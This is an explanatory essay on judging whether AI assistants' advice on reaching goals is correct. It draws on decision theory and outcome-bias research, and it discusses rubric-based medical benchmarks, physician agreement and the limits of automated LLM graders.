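# How to judge whether an AI assistant's advice on reaching a goal is correct

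## What it means for advice about means to be correct

Means-end advice recommends a way to reach a goal that a person already has. A doctor gives it to a patient who wants to be rid of back pain, and an accountant gives it to a shop owner who wants a lower tax bill. AI assistants now give a lot of it too. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) cites research in which practical guidance was the most common single use of ChatGPT and a third of US adults reported using chatbots for health questions. The correctness of such advice is harder to judge than it seems, because people can follow good advice and fail, or follow bad advice and succeed.

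Philosophers call this subject instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. A means is any action that may help bring about the end. It may cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or meet a precondition for it, as registering does for attending a conference. An action with only some chance of helping still counts as a means, and most of the actions people ask assistants about are of this kind.

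Evaluators of advice easily confuse three questions: whether the goal is good, whether the stated facts are true, and whether the recommended action serves the goal. Immanuel Kant separated the goal from the means in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. In matters of skill, he wrote, "there is no question whether the end is rational and good", and a physician's instructions for a cure and a poisoner's for a certain death are of equal value in that each achieves its purpose. One may well want an assistant to refuse to help the poisoner because of the goal, but that refusal doesn't settle whether the instructions would have worked.

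Whether the facts in a piece of advice are true is also a separate question from whether the means it recommends suit the goal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants a gin and tonic adds tonic to the contents of a bottle that she thinks holds gin but that actually holds petrol. She reasons correctly, but her false belief ruins the result. The opposite failure, in which a reply contains only true sentences but recommends the wrong thing, is harder to spot.

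### The parts of a recommendation

Ariel and Laban describe a user who has just lost a job, is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. An assistant that offers reassurance and suggests reaching out to friends may say nothing false, but it has misread the user's goal, which was to learn a first step. Ariel and Laban call this goal displacement. Their raters ignore the purely supportive sentences and judge whether the rest still answers the question. In 130 scenarios where a hard fact stood in the way of the obvious answer, the rate of goal displacement ranged from 0.0% to 37.7% across 18 language models. Models also made the opposite error. When users wanted comfort, the worst model responded with unrequested problem-solving in 41.9% of cases.

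A better reply would tell the same user to file for unemployment benefit today, because processing takes two to three weeks. It would also tell them to work out their monthly spending and to look into continuing their employer's health insurance before cancelling it. Each part of this reply can be wrong while the others are right.

Advice about means relies on facts about the user's situation, some given by the user and some filled in by the assistant. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) strictly separates the two. A car buyer who mentions harsh winters has given the assistant a reason to ask about snow, but an assistant that concludes the buyer must have all-wheel drive has added its own requirement. An assistant can also turn a request for an "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only".

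The advice also makes a causal claim, here that filing today brings money sooner than filing next month. This claim is about the difference between two courses of action, not just whether the action plays some part in the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient a drug that relieves pain. A second drug would neutralise the first, then combine with it to form a third that also relieves the pain. The second drug would be among the causes of the relief, but the patient would gain nothing from it. Advice can be superfluous in the same way, and satisfied users will find this hard to notice because they reached their goal.

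A means that is sure to work can still be the wrong choice if it costs too much or is too risky. Flying to Alaska will get a person to a job there, but it is poor advice if the fare is more than the job would pay and a merchant ship offers free passage.

Finally, the action has to be feasible for this user. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who must accept a commission before he can review a book but is very unlikely to write the review once he accepts. "Accept" is good advice for a colleague who delivers on time. Philosophers dispute whether Procrastinate may cite his own unreliability as a reason to decline, but an adviser who wants the book reviewed has to take it into account. Ariel and Laban score feasibility separately, so a reply can score well on substance but badly on feasibility if it doesn't account for an eligibility cutoff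 the user has missed.

Breaking a recommendation into parts also shows that there can be several right answers. Hallak and colleagues consider product advice good if it meets the user's firm requirements, rests on accurate facts and makes a defensible trade-off among preferences. If a family needs six seats for at most $20,000, recommending a five-seat car is an error, but the choice between two suitable minivans may be a matter of taste. The researchers' scheme lists 19 ways advice can fail. A rubric (a written list of criteria with points) can score such failures separately, unlike a test that checks for a match with one approved product.

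### Two standards

Even when the goal is clear and the facts are right, "the right advice" could mean two things. Advice is correct on the evidence if the recommended action had the best prospects of achieving the user's goal, given what could be known at the time. It is best in result if the action turned out to serve the goal better than the alternatives would have.

The usual way to make "best prospects" exact is the expected-utility rule, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, call the major theory of decision-making under risk. Weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and prefer the action with the highest total:

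EV(a) = Σ P(o | a, E) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*. P(o | a, E) is the probability of *o* if the user takes action *a*, given the evidence *E*, and U(o) is the outcome's worth to the user. The rule has exceptions. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, notes that the calculation can take too long to be worth making, and that guarding against the worst case may be more appropriate when the risks fall mainly on one person or group.

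The best-known argument for the evidence standard is another case of Jackson's. A physician, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which, so each has an even chance of being the cure. If a cure is worth 100, relief 80 and death −10,000, drug A has an expected value of about 80, and B and C have −4,950 each. Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give A, even though she knows it isn't the drug with the best result. Under the evidence standard, then, correct advice can recommend an action that the adviser knows will not turn out best.

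Defenders of the result standard reply that Jill ought to give the cure but would be blameless for giving A. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that this leaves Jill with no guidance towards the one choice that everybody finds reasonable. The objection is strong for advice, since the user asked for guidance.

The result standard still has much in its favor. The patient came to be cured and has little interest in how well anyone reasoned. Mason points out that when Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she will naturally say that B would have been the right one, because that is how doctors do better next time. And if a whole field is mistaken about a treatment, reviewers who learned from the same textbooks as the adviser will approve the same mistake, and only results can expose it.

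Applying the evidence standard also requires deciding whose evidence counts. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure walks in on Jill. The colleague will say "give C", and this seems true even though Jill's own evidence so far favours A. Kiesewetter argues that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, and by then the colleague will have told her. If Jill can't hear the colleague, or has good reason to distrust them, A remains the right choice. Whether an assistant's advice is correct therefore depends partly on whether the user has grounds to believe it. The adviser should be judged on the evidence available when it gives the advice, including whatever it could have learned by asking. An assistant that recommends a drug without asking about allergies is not excused because the user didn't mention one. However, the standard should not require perfect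 rationality. Mason bases it on the beliefs and probability estimates of a reasonable agent who is "rational enough", since an ideally rational agent would seldom end up in the situations that real people face.

The evidence standard is the one to use for judging a single piece of advice, but results across many people are the best check on whether the evaluator has the probabilities right.

### Outcome bias

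People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, the average gap between the ratings for good and bad outcomes was 0.70 points.

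Outcomes, including those of gambles not taken, also affected ratings in another of the experiments, which used a fair roulette wheel. The students might have suspected the physician of knowing more than the description told them, but with a fair wheel there is nothing more to know. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated a man's thinking 7.5 if he turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 and won, and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the sure $200, they rated his thinking 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

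In the last experiment, 111 students considered letting a classmate choose card decks for them in a game where a red card won $20. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card is some evidence that the unknown deck has too few red cards. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing, although the losing classmate had made the better decision.

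Knowing about the error gives little protection. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, and those seven showed the bias anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after death. Unlike the students, most of them thought the outcome should count, but even among the 44 who thought it should not, ratings were lower after death (0.96) than after success (1.71). The replication used a single scenario, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other kinds of decision, but its direction is about as well established as any finding in this literature.

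Baron and Hershey name two situations in which an outcome is still fair evidence about a decision. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. In the second, the probabilities themselves are uncertain, so each outcome is evidence about them. People who evaluate an assistant's advice are often in the second situation because nobody tells them the true probabilities, so they need to know how much they can learn from one outcome.

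### An example with numbers

A woman wants to pass a licensing exam at the next sitting. Course A gets 70% of people like her through and course B 50%, at the same price and with the same effort. An assistant recommends A. The advice is correct on the evidence, and in 3 cases out of 10 the person who follows it will fail. (Price could change the verdict. If passing is worth 100, and A costs 30 where B costs 5, then B comes out ahead by 45 to 40.)

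Suppose an evaluator thinks the recommended course is equally likely to be the one with the 70% pass rate or the one with the 50% pass rate. When the woman passes, the probability that she took the better course rises from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. It would have dropped to 38% if she had failed. Even if ten people took the course and seven passed, the probability would rise only to 69%.

Nor does her pass show that the advice was best in result. For that one would need the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had she taken course B, and nobody ever observes it for the same person. The pass rates do not reveal it either. Each row below describes a possible population of 100 people:

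| How the courses overlap | Would pass with either | Only with A | Only with B | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| No connection | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| As little as possible | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

In every row, 70 people would pass with A and 50 with B. The number who would have done better by ignoring the advice is 0, 15 or 30, depending on the row. Comparing pass rates can't distinguish the rows, however many people are included.

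Researchers can establish which course gives students the better chance of passing on average. The cleanest way is a randomised trial, which assigns students to A or B by chance. Any differences between the groups at the start, in talent, motivation or anything else, are then due to luck, so the B group's pass rate is an estimate of what the A group would have achieved with B. If students chose for themselves, keener ones might choose A and make it look better than it is.

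Luck still has to average out, which takes numbers. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the trial) of detecting a real one. For two success rates p and q, the number of people needed for each option is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.7 and 0.5 this gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 people per course.

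### Delay, chance and unobserved results

The exam is an easy case because the result comes at the next sitting, the gap between the courses is wide, and a pass or fail is recorded. Much of the advice people care about has none of these features.

When the harms of a choice come before its benefits, early results can support the wrong conclusion, however many patients are studied. In the bypass case, the deaths from surgery come at once, while the added years of life begin a decade later, when the man would have turned 65. A study that stopped after one year would count the 8% who die from surgery but none of the added years.

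Real differences between options are much harder to distinguish from chance when the options are close in quality. If course B had a pass rate of 65%, five points below course A's, a trial would need nearly 1,400 people per course instead of 90. Those five points still matter to the person asking, but no user, and hardly any adviser, will see enough cases to notice the difference.

Some outcomes are never known. Baron and Hershey could tell their subjects what the rejected gamble would have paid, but they note that in medicine the forgone outcome is usually unknown. An investor can check the price of a share she did not buy, but someone who turned down a job cannot find out how that career would have gone. When the advice comes from an AI assistant, the evaluator may not even learn whether the user followed it or what happened next, because the user closes the conversation.

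## Expert review against written criteria

Most evaluators have to judge advice before they can see its results. In expert review, people qualified in the field assess the advice itself. A physician can see that a dose is ten times too high without waiting for someone to take it. Expert review can establish whether advice is correct on the evidence, but not whether it would have produced the best result.

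When a reviewer gives a reply seven out of ten, others can't tell why. Researchers therefore ask experts to write a rubric for each case, then check the reply against each criterion. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar et al., 2025) describes it as 5,000 realistic conversations between a language model and members of the public or health professionals. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part.

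### From a case to a grade

Scores depend largely on which cases are chosen. HealthBench covers seven themes, including emergencies, questions that lack essential details, and questions on which the medical evidence is weak. OpenAI also set apart 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly. For *ClinConsensus*, a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts grade three models' replies and removed the cases in which those replies earned more than half the marks. A low score on such a collection is weak evidence of how often an assistant goes wrong in everyday use, because the easy questions are gone.

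Next, the experts write the criteria. A reader of the reply should be able to answer each one with yes or no. "States a specific dose" meets this standard, but "handles the dosage well" leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as good. Zheng and colleagues tried lists of different lengths and found that short lists missed the core of a case, while long ones spread the marks over minor details. They settled on 30 criteria because most cases needed between 28 and 32. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of those that passed the screening.

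Reviewers should not know who wrote a reply, what the other reviewers thought of it, or how the case turned out. Knowing the outcome can bias their judgment of the advice (outcome bias). In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), three physicians rated each possible action without seeing one another's ratings. They rated actions instead of finished replies, so a model's fluent style could not sway them.

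Finally, a grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In the large medical collections, an automated grader does most of the marking, and physicians check it by marking a sample of the same replies. At least two physicians mark each item in the sample, which also shows how often they agree.

### Adding up points

Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things a reply should do, negative points for things it should not do. Ravichandran and colleagues set out the calculation as follows:

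score = (points of all criteria the reply meets) / (sum of all positive points)

Any result below 0 counts as 0. To "meet" a negative criterion is to commit the fault it describes.

The arithmetic works equally well outside medicine. Suppose an expert in household finance writes five criteria for answering the user who has lost a job and wants to know what to do first, and an assistant replies: "Losing a job is frightening. Apply for unemployment benefit today, because it takes weeks to arrive. Sort out health insurance before your employer's cover ends, and add up what you spend each month. If you run short, take out a payday loan."

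| Criterion | Points | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to apply for unemployment benefit now | +10 | 10 |
| Tells the user to arrange health insurance before cover ends | +6 | 6 |
| Tells the user to work out monthly spending | +5 | 5 |
| Acknowledges the user's fear | +4 | 4 |
| Recommends a high-interest loan | −8 | −8 |
| Total | 25 available | 17 |

The reply scores 17/25, or 0.68. A shorter reply with only the advice on benefit and spending would score lower, at 15/25, or 0.60, even though it does not push someone without an income into expensive debt. Raising the penalty to the maximum of 10 would only make the scores equal. A penalty also has less effect as the list of positive criteria grows. With 100 points available, a fault worth −10 lowers the score by 0.10.

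Rubric writers can partly correct for this by counting a serious omission twice. Ravichandran and colleagues show a HealthBench case in which a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and their blood pressure keeps falling. A reply gains 10 points for calling for emergency help within the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. It gains 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. A reply that mentions fluids but neither calls for help nor gives a dose scores −3 out of 25, which becomes 0.

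Experts assign the points according to how important they think each criterion is. A score of 0.68 doesn't mean that the advice has a 68% chance of working or is 68% as good as the best advice available.

### No credit below a minimum

Zheng and colleagues object to averages because a reply can pick up scattered points while missing what matters in the case. The 30 criteria in ClinConsensus all have equal weight, and a reply earns nothing until it meets ten of them. After that, credit rises in equal steps:

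case score = 100 × max(0, s − 9) / 21

Here *s* is the number of criteria met. Meeting nine criteria earns 0, ten earns 4.8, twenty earns 52.4 and all thirty earns 100. The overall score is the average across cases.

Two assistants with the same plain average can get very different scores. Suppose one meets 9 criteria in each of two cases, while the other meets none in one case and 18 in the other. Both meet 30% of the criteria overall, but the steady assistant scores 0 and the erratic one scores 21.4. Which is the better adviser depends on whether users can tell when the erratic one has failed.

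The minimum of ten is based on physicians' answers. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals to respond to 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded the responses. On average, the responses met 10.19 of the 30 criteria. The median was 9, so at least half would have earned no credit.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 language models. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting 52.1% of the criteria with a threshold score of 32.9, and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, with 39.6% and 17.8. The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as clear communication and disclaimers, but 38.8% of those specific to the case. In 160 cases no model reached the minimum. In one of these, a cancer patient's immunotherapy had probably inflamed the lungs. The models met 27.6% of the criteria for this case on average, and all of them left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing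 the side effects.

Even with the threshold, strengths can offset faults. ClinConsensus deducts nothing for unsafe advice, so a reply that meets 20 criteria and also recommends a lethal dose still scores 52.4. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave weights and penalties to future work.

### Weighing the harm advice could do

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM collection of cases in response to that gap. The cases come from questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians searched a database of 4,356 such consultations for ones with enough detail and clinical significance, picked 149, and altered details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then had to unanimously approve both the case and its recommendations. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. In one, a 68-year-old woman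 with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue.

The team then tried to list everything a reply might plausibly recommend. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, good and bad, and a physician working with two models merged the duplicates, which left 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29, of whom 23 were specialists or subspecialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that omitting the action could harm the patient, and a rating of 3 or less means that recommending it could. Ratings of 9 and 1 stand for severe harm, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action that same rating.

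Wu and colleagues compare two replies about the melanoma patient. GPT-5.5's reply recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The weaker reply, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, made a dangerous recommendation sound reasonable. It recommended going ahead with a slower infusion after preventive medication, partly because she had no alternatives and wanted to continue.

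Wu and colleagues compare models overall by combining two fractions. Precision is the share of a reply's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the reply included. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one appropriate action whose omission could do severe harm, two where the harm would be moderate and four where it would be mild, for a total weight of 44. A reply that includes everything except the most important action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, while a reply with only that action has a recall of 24/44, or 55%. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, not because anyone had established that a severe error is 24 times as bad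 as a mild one.

Wu and colleagues' 2026 revision covers 20 language models and 4 AI tools made for clinicians, which look up medical sources before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. AMBOSS says in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its own clinical tool had the 2.9% rate. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest.

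The data do not support Klaus and MacCarthy's general conclusion that even the best model's replies on health could do severe harm almost one time in ten. The cases were perplexing ones that a physician chose to send to a specialist, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the frequency of harm in real care. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the grader counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it.

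An adviser that never recommended any action could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the models. Because such an adviser can err only by omission, a reply in the other 63% of cases could do severe harm only by recommending something wrong.

Patients ask different questions than physicians do. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patient questions to four older models and found that 5% to 13% of the replies were unsafe, depending on the model.

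Wu and colleagues also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, so some of the good scores on the original cases depended on incidental details in the patient's description.

Different rubrics can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tool OpenEvidence scored 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. In NOHARM, the clinical tools, which included OpenEvidence, scored higher as a group than the general-purpose models. The studies used different model versions, which may explain part of the reversal. The criteria probably matter too, because HealthBench gives points for clear communication and for tailoring the answer to the person asking, while NOHARM scores only the actions the reply recommends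 to the physician.

### How often experts agree

For a subset of HealthBench replies, OpenAI had physicians mark the same items independently. Each item is one reply paired with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these data, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 items. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items.

Agreement on the remaining 77.5% is less impressive than it sounds. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%, of the items. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

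κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Since 94% of the items had exactly two graders, the figures above give a fair estimate of (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

Physicians agree much more when the question is narrow. Wu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 between physicians who judged whether a reply contained a particular action, with partial matches allowed. It is harder to judge whether the action was a good idea. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement for actions rated appropriate or inappropriate, but they count ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing, although these stand for mild, moderate and severe harm.

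Zheng and colleagues compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions. They used macro-F1, which scores agreement on the "met" and "unmet" decisions separately and averages the two, so that the more common answer doesn't dominate. The score ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the replies. The physicians often disagreed about replies that were broadly plausible but omitted a decisive point, such as when to go to hospital.

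Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why physicians disagree on HealthBench. Differences in how strict physicians are accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to the way particular physicians respond to particular cases, together with plain inconsistency. That reading somewhat overstates the disagreement. One reply can meet a criterion that another misses, so the remainder must also include real differences in quality.

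Missing information was the clearest identifiable cause of disagreement. The physicians split on 28.0% of the items when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the medicine itself was unsettled, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Unsettled medicine probably made little difference because physicians can agree that the evidence is thin and that a reply should say so, just as people agree on drug A in Jill's case.

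Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, and their specialty and the wording of the criteria explain little more. No physician in the data marked the same item twice, so some of the splits may come from physicians who would have marked the item differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline sample again gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

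When two qualified reviewers disagree, an evaluator who calls the advice "correct" is only siding with one of them. It is more honest to call advice correct only where reviewers agree, and to report the disputed share separately. If the disagreement comes from missing information, the evaluator should also ask whether the assistant should have requested it. Even agreement doesn't prove that advice is correct, because reviewers may share the same habits. Wu and colleagues note that their raters mostly reflected the habits of academic medical centres.

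Disagreement also limits how well any grader, human or automated, can do. A grader gives one verdict per item, so it can match both physicians when they agree but only one when they disagree. Its agreement with a randomly chosen physician on the HealthBench items therefore cannot exceed roughly 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or 89%. Another physician would agree about 77.5% of the time. A grader that scores between these figures agrees with physicians more often than they agree with each other. A grader that reached 95% would have to be predicting the individual habits of the physicians who made the answer key, which would not show better judgement about the advice.

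### What reviewers miss and what they catch

The main objection to expert review is that reviewers see only the written record, and that a rubric favours replies that mention everything. There is good evidence for the second point. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to be complete, the general-purpose models scored higher, although the instruction added no medical knowledge. In ClinConsensus, all 11 models met a larger share of the criteria than the physicians' own responses did. Different graders marked the models' and physicians' responses, but the models' grader was stricter than physicians, so the true gap may be larger. Either the models advise better than hospital physicians, or the criteria include more than a competent physician thinks necessary to write down.

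The same ambiguity arose when Wu and colleagues asked 101 US physicians to write plans for NOHARM cases. Plans scored higher when physicians had an AI assistant, but still lower than those of leading models working alone. Physicians often left out the assistant's appropriate recommendations, and the rubric counts each of these as an omission. A physician may have overlooked the recommendation or decided that the patient already had enough to do. Wu and colleagues concede that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not regard as part of their answer.

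Length alone does not seem to decide the rankings. When Wu and colleagues deducted points for long replies, the order of the models barely changed. But this does not show whether a person does better with ten instructions than with three. Someone who will act on only one piece of advice needs the most important one to stand out, but a reviewer with a checklist gives it full marks wherever it appears in the reply. The reviewer also cannot see whether the user understood the advice, could afford it or would follow it. Trials in which real people receive the advice have sometimes contradicted the reviewers.

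Unlike a study of results, expert review can catch dangerous advice before anyone is harmed. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence's medication errors, which included misread research and a dangerously high drug dose. A pharmacist can recognise such a dose on sight, and the company can correct it the same week. A trial would have to wait for patients to take the drug, and no ethics board would allow the trial once anyone had noticed the error.

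The rarer such errors are, the more replies reviewers must read to find one. If one reply in 100 contains a dangerous dose, a reviewer who reads 300 random replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the error occurs once in 10,000 replies, the reviewer must read 30,000 for the same chance. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to reviews that only sample an assistant's output. Reviewers can improve the odds by choosing cases in which a wrong answer would be dangerous, but then they no longer know how often such cases come up.

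## Automated graders and reviewers who know less than the adviser

Expert review is too slow and expensive for the number of replies that evaluators want to check. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, which required 825,000 yes-or-no decisions. A physician who spent ten seconds on each would need more than a year of full-time work. Evaluators therefore leave most of the scoring to automated graders, which are language models used in place of human reviewers.

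Expert review is also limited because an assistant may know something the reviewer doesn't, and more money can't solve that. A reviewer who judges replies by her own opinion will then mark good advice as wrong. An automated grader has the same weakness.

### Building a grader and checking it against experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used automated graders. Developers usually start with a general-purpose model and write instructions that set its task, such as scoring a reply against a rubric or choosing the better of two replies. The instructions sometimes include examples that experts have marked. Some developers also supply clinical guidelines, combine the votes of several graders, or train a model on experts' marks.

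Zheng and colleagues built two graders for ClinConsensus. GPT-5.1 worked from instructions alone. It received a case, a reply and a single criterion, and returned "met" or "not met" with a short reason. They trained the other grader, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, on 52,209 decisions by physicians. They compared both graders with physicians on replies from 11 models whose replies were not used in training. The average macro-F1 against the physicians' decisions was 0.76 for GPT-5.1 and 0.83 for the trained model. Two groups of physicians scored 0.77 against each other.

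GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The choice of grader affected the ranking of models less, since four of the top five were the same with either grader. An automated grader's absolute scores therefore deserve less trust than its rankings.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of GPT-4 as a judge of specialist advice in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had two models answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, and so did GPT-4. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Instructing GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four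 points in each field. It agreed more often with lay people, at 80%.

The written explanations suggest why. One psychologist called a reply harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also favoured detailed answers, while the experts often wanted shorter ones that a client could take in.

Newer graders come closer to experts, at least in some fields. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared 10 pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts for each pair. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them.

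| Subject | Grader | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics (Szymanski and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Agreement | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health (Szymanski and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Agreement | 60% | 72% |
| Chinese medical cases (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | GPT-5.5 | Agreement | 68% | 58% |
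| Research ideas (*InsightPro*) | GPT-6 Astra | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The last two rows are less impressive than they look. When experts agree on only 58% of choices between two reports, which is not far above chance, matching them is weak evidence that a grader is right. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts' agreement only on soundness, which is probably the quality closest to whether a plan would work. The experts also agreed least on soundness.

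Agreement between automated graders and experts varies with the subject, even within one profession. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 graded German law exams using a sample solution and a rubric. Its agreement with expert graders was 0.91 in public law but 0.60 in criminal law, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement also depends on how it is defined. Li and colleagues found a median agreement of 83% across 13 healthcare studies. But in one study, a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

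If evaluators know how often a grader errs, they can correct its totals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is

share of advice that is correct = (a − f) / (t − f)

where *a* is the share of all replies that the grader approves, *t* is the share of correct replies that it approves, and *f* is the share of wrong replies that it approves. Suppose a grader approves 72% of replies, including 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The corrected share is 0.42 / 0.60, or 70%. If it approves 40% of the wrong ones, the corrected share drops to 64%.

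The correction doesn't identify which replies are wrong, and estimating *t* and *f* requires a sample marked by experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared possible graders for an AI dental hygiene coach and acknowledges that, without an expert, such comparisons cannot establish whether any grader is correct.

### Shared errors and self-preference

A grader can miss an error because it would have made the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

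This distorts scores in a predictable way. Suppose a grader can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and approves only answers that match its own. A weak adviser gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. If the grader and adviser give the same wrong answer to 12 of those 20, the grader approves 72 answers. A strong adviser gets all 80 right and 10 more. The grader rejects those 10 but approves 6 of the adviser's 10 wrong answers, so it approves 86 in total. The measured gap between the advisers is 14 points, while the true gap is 30. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice: graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

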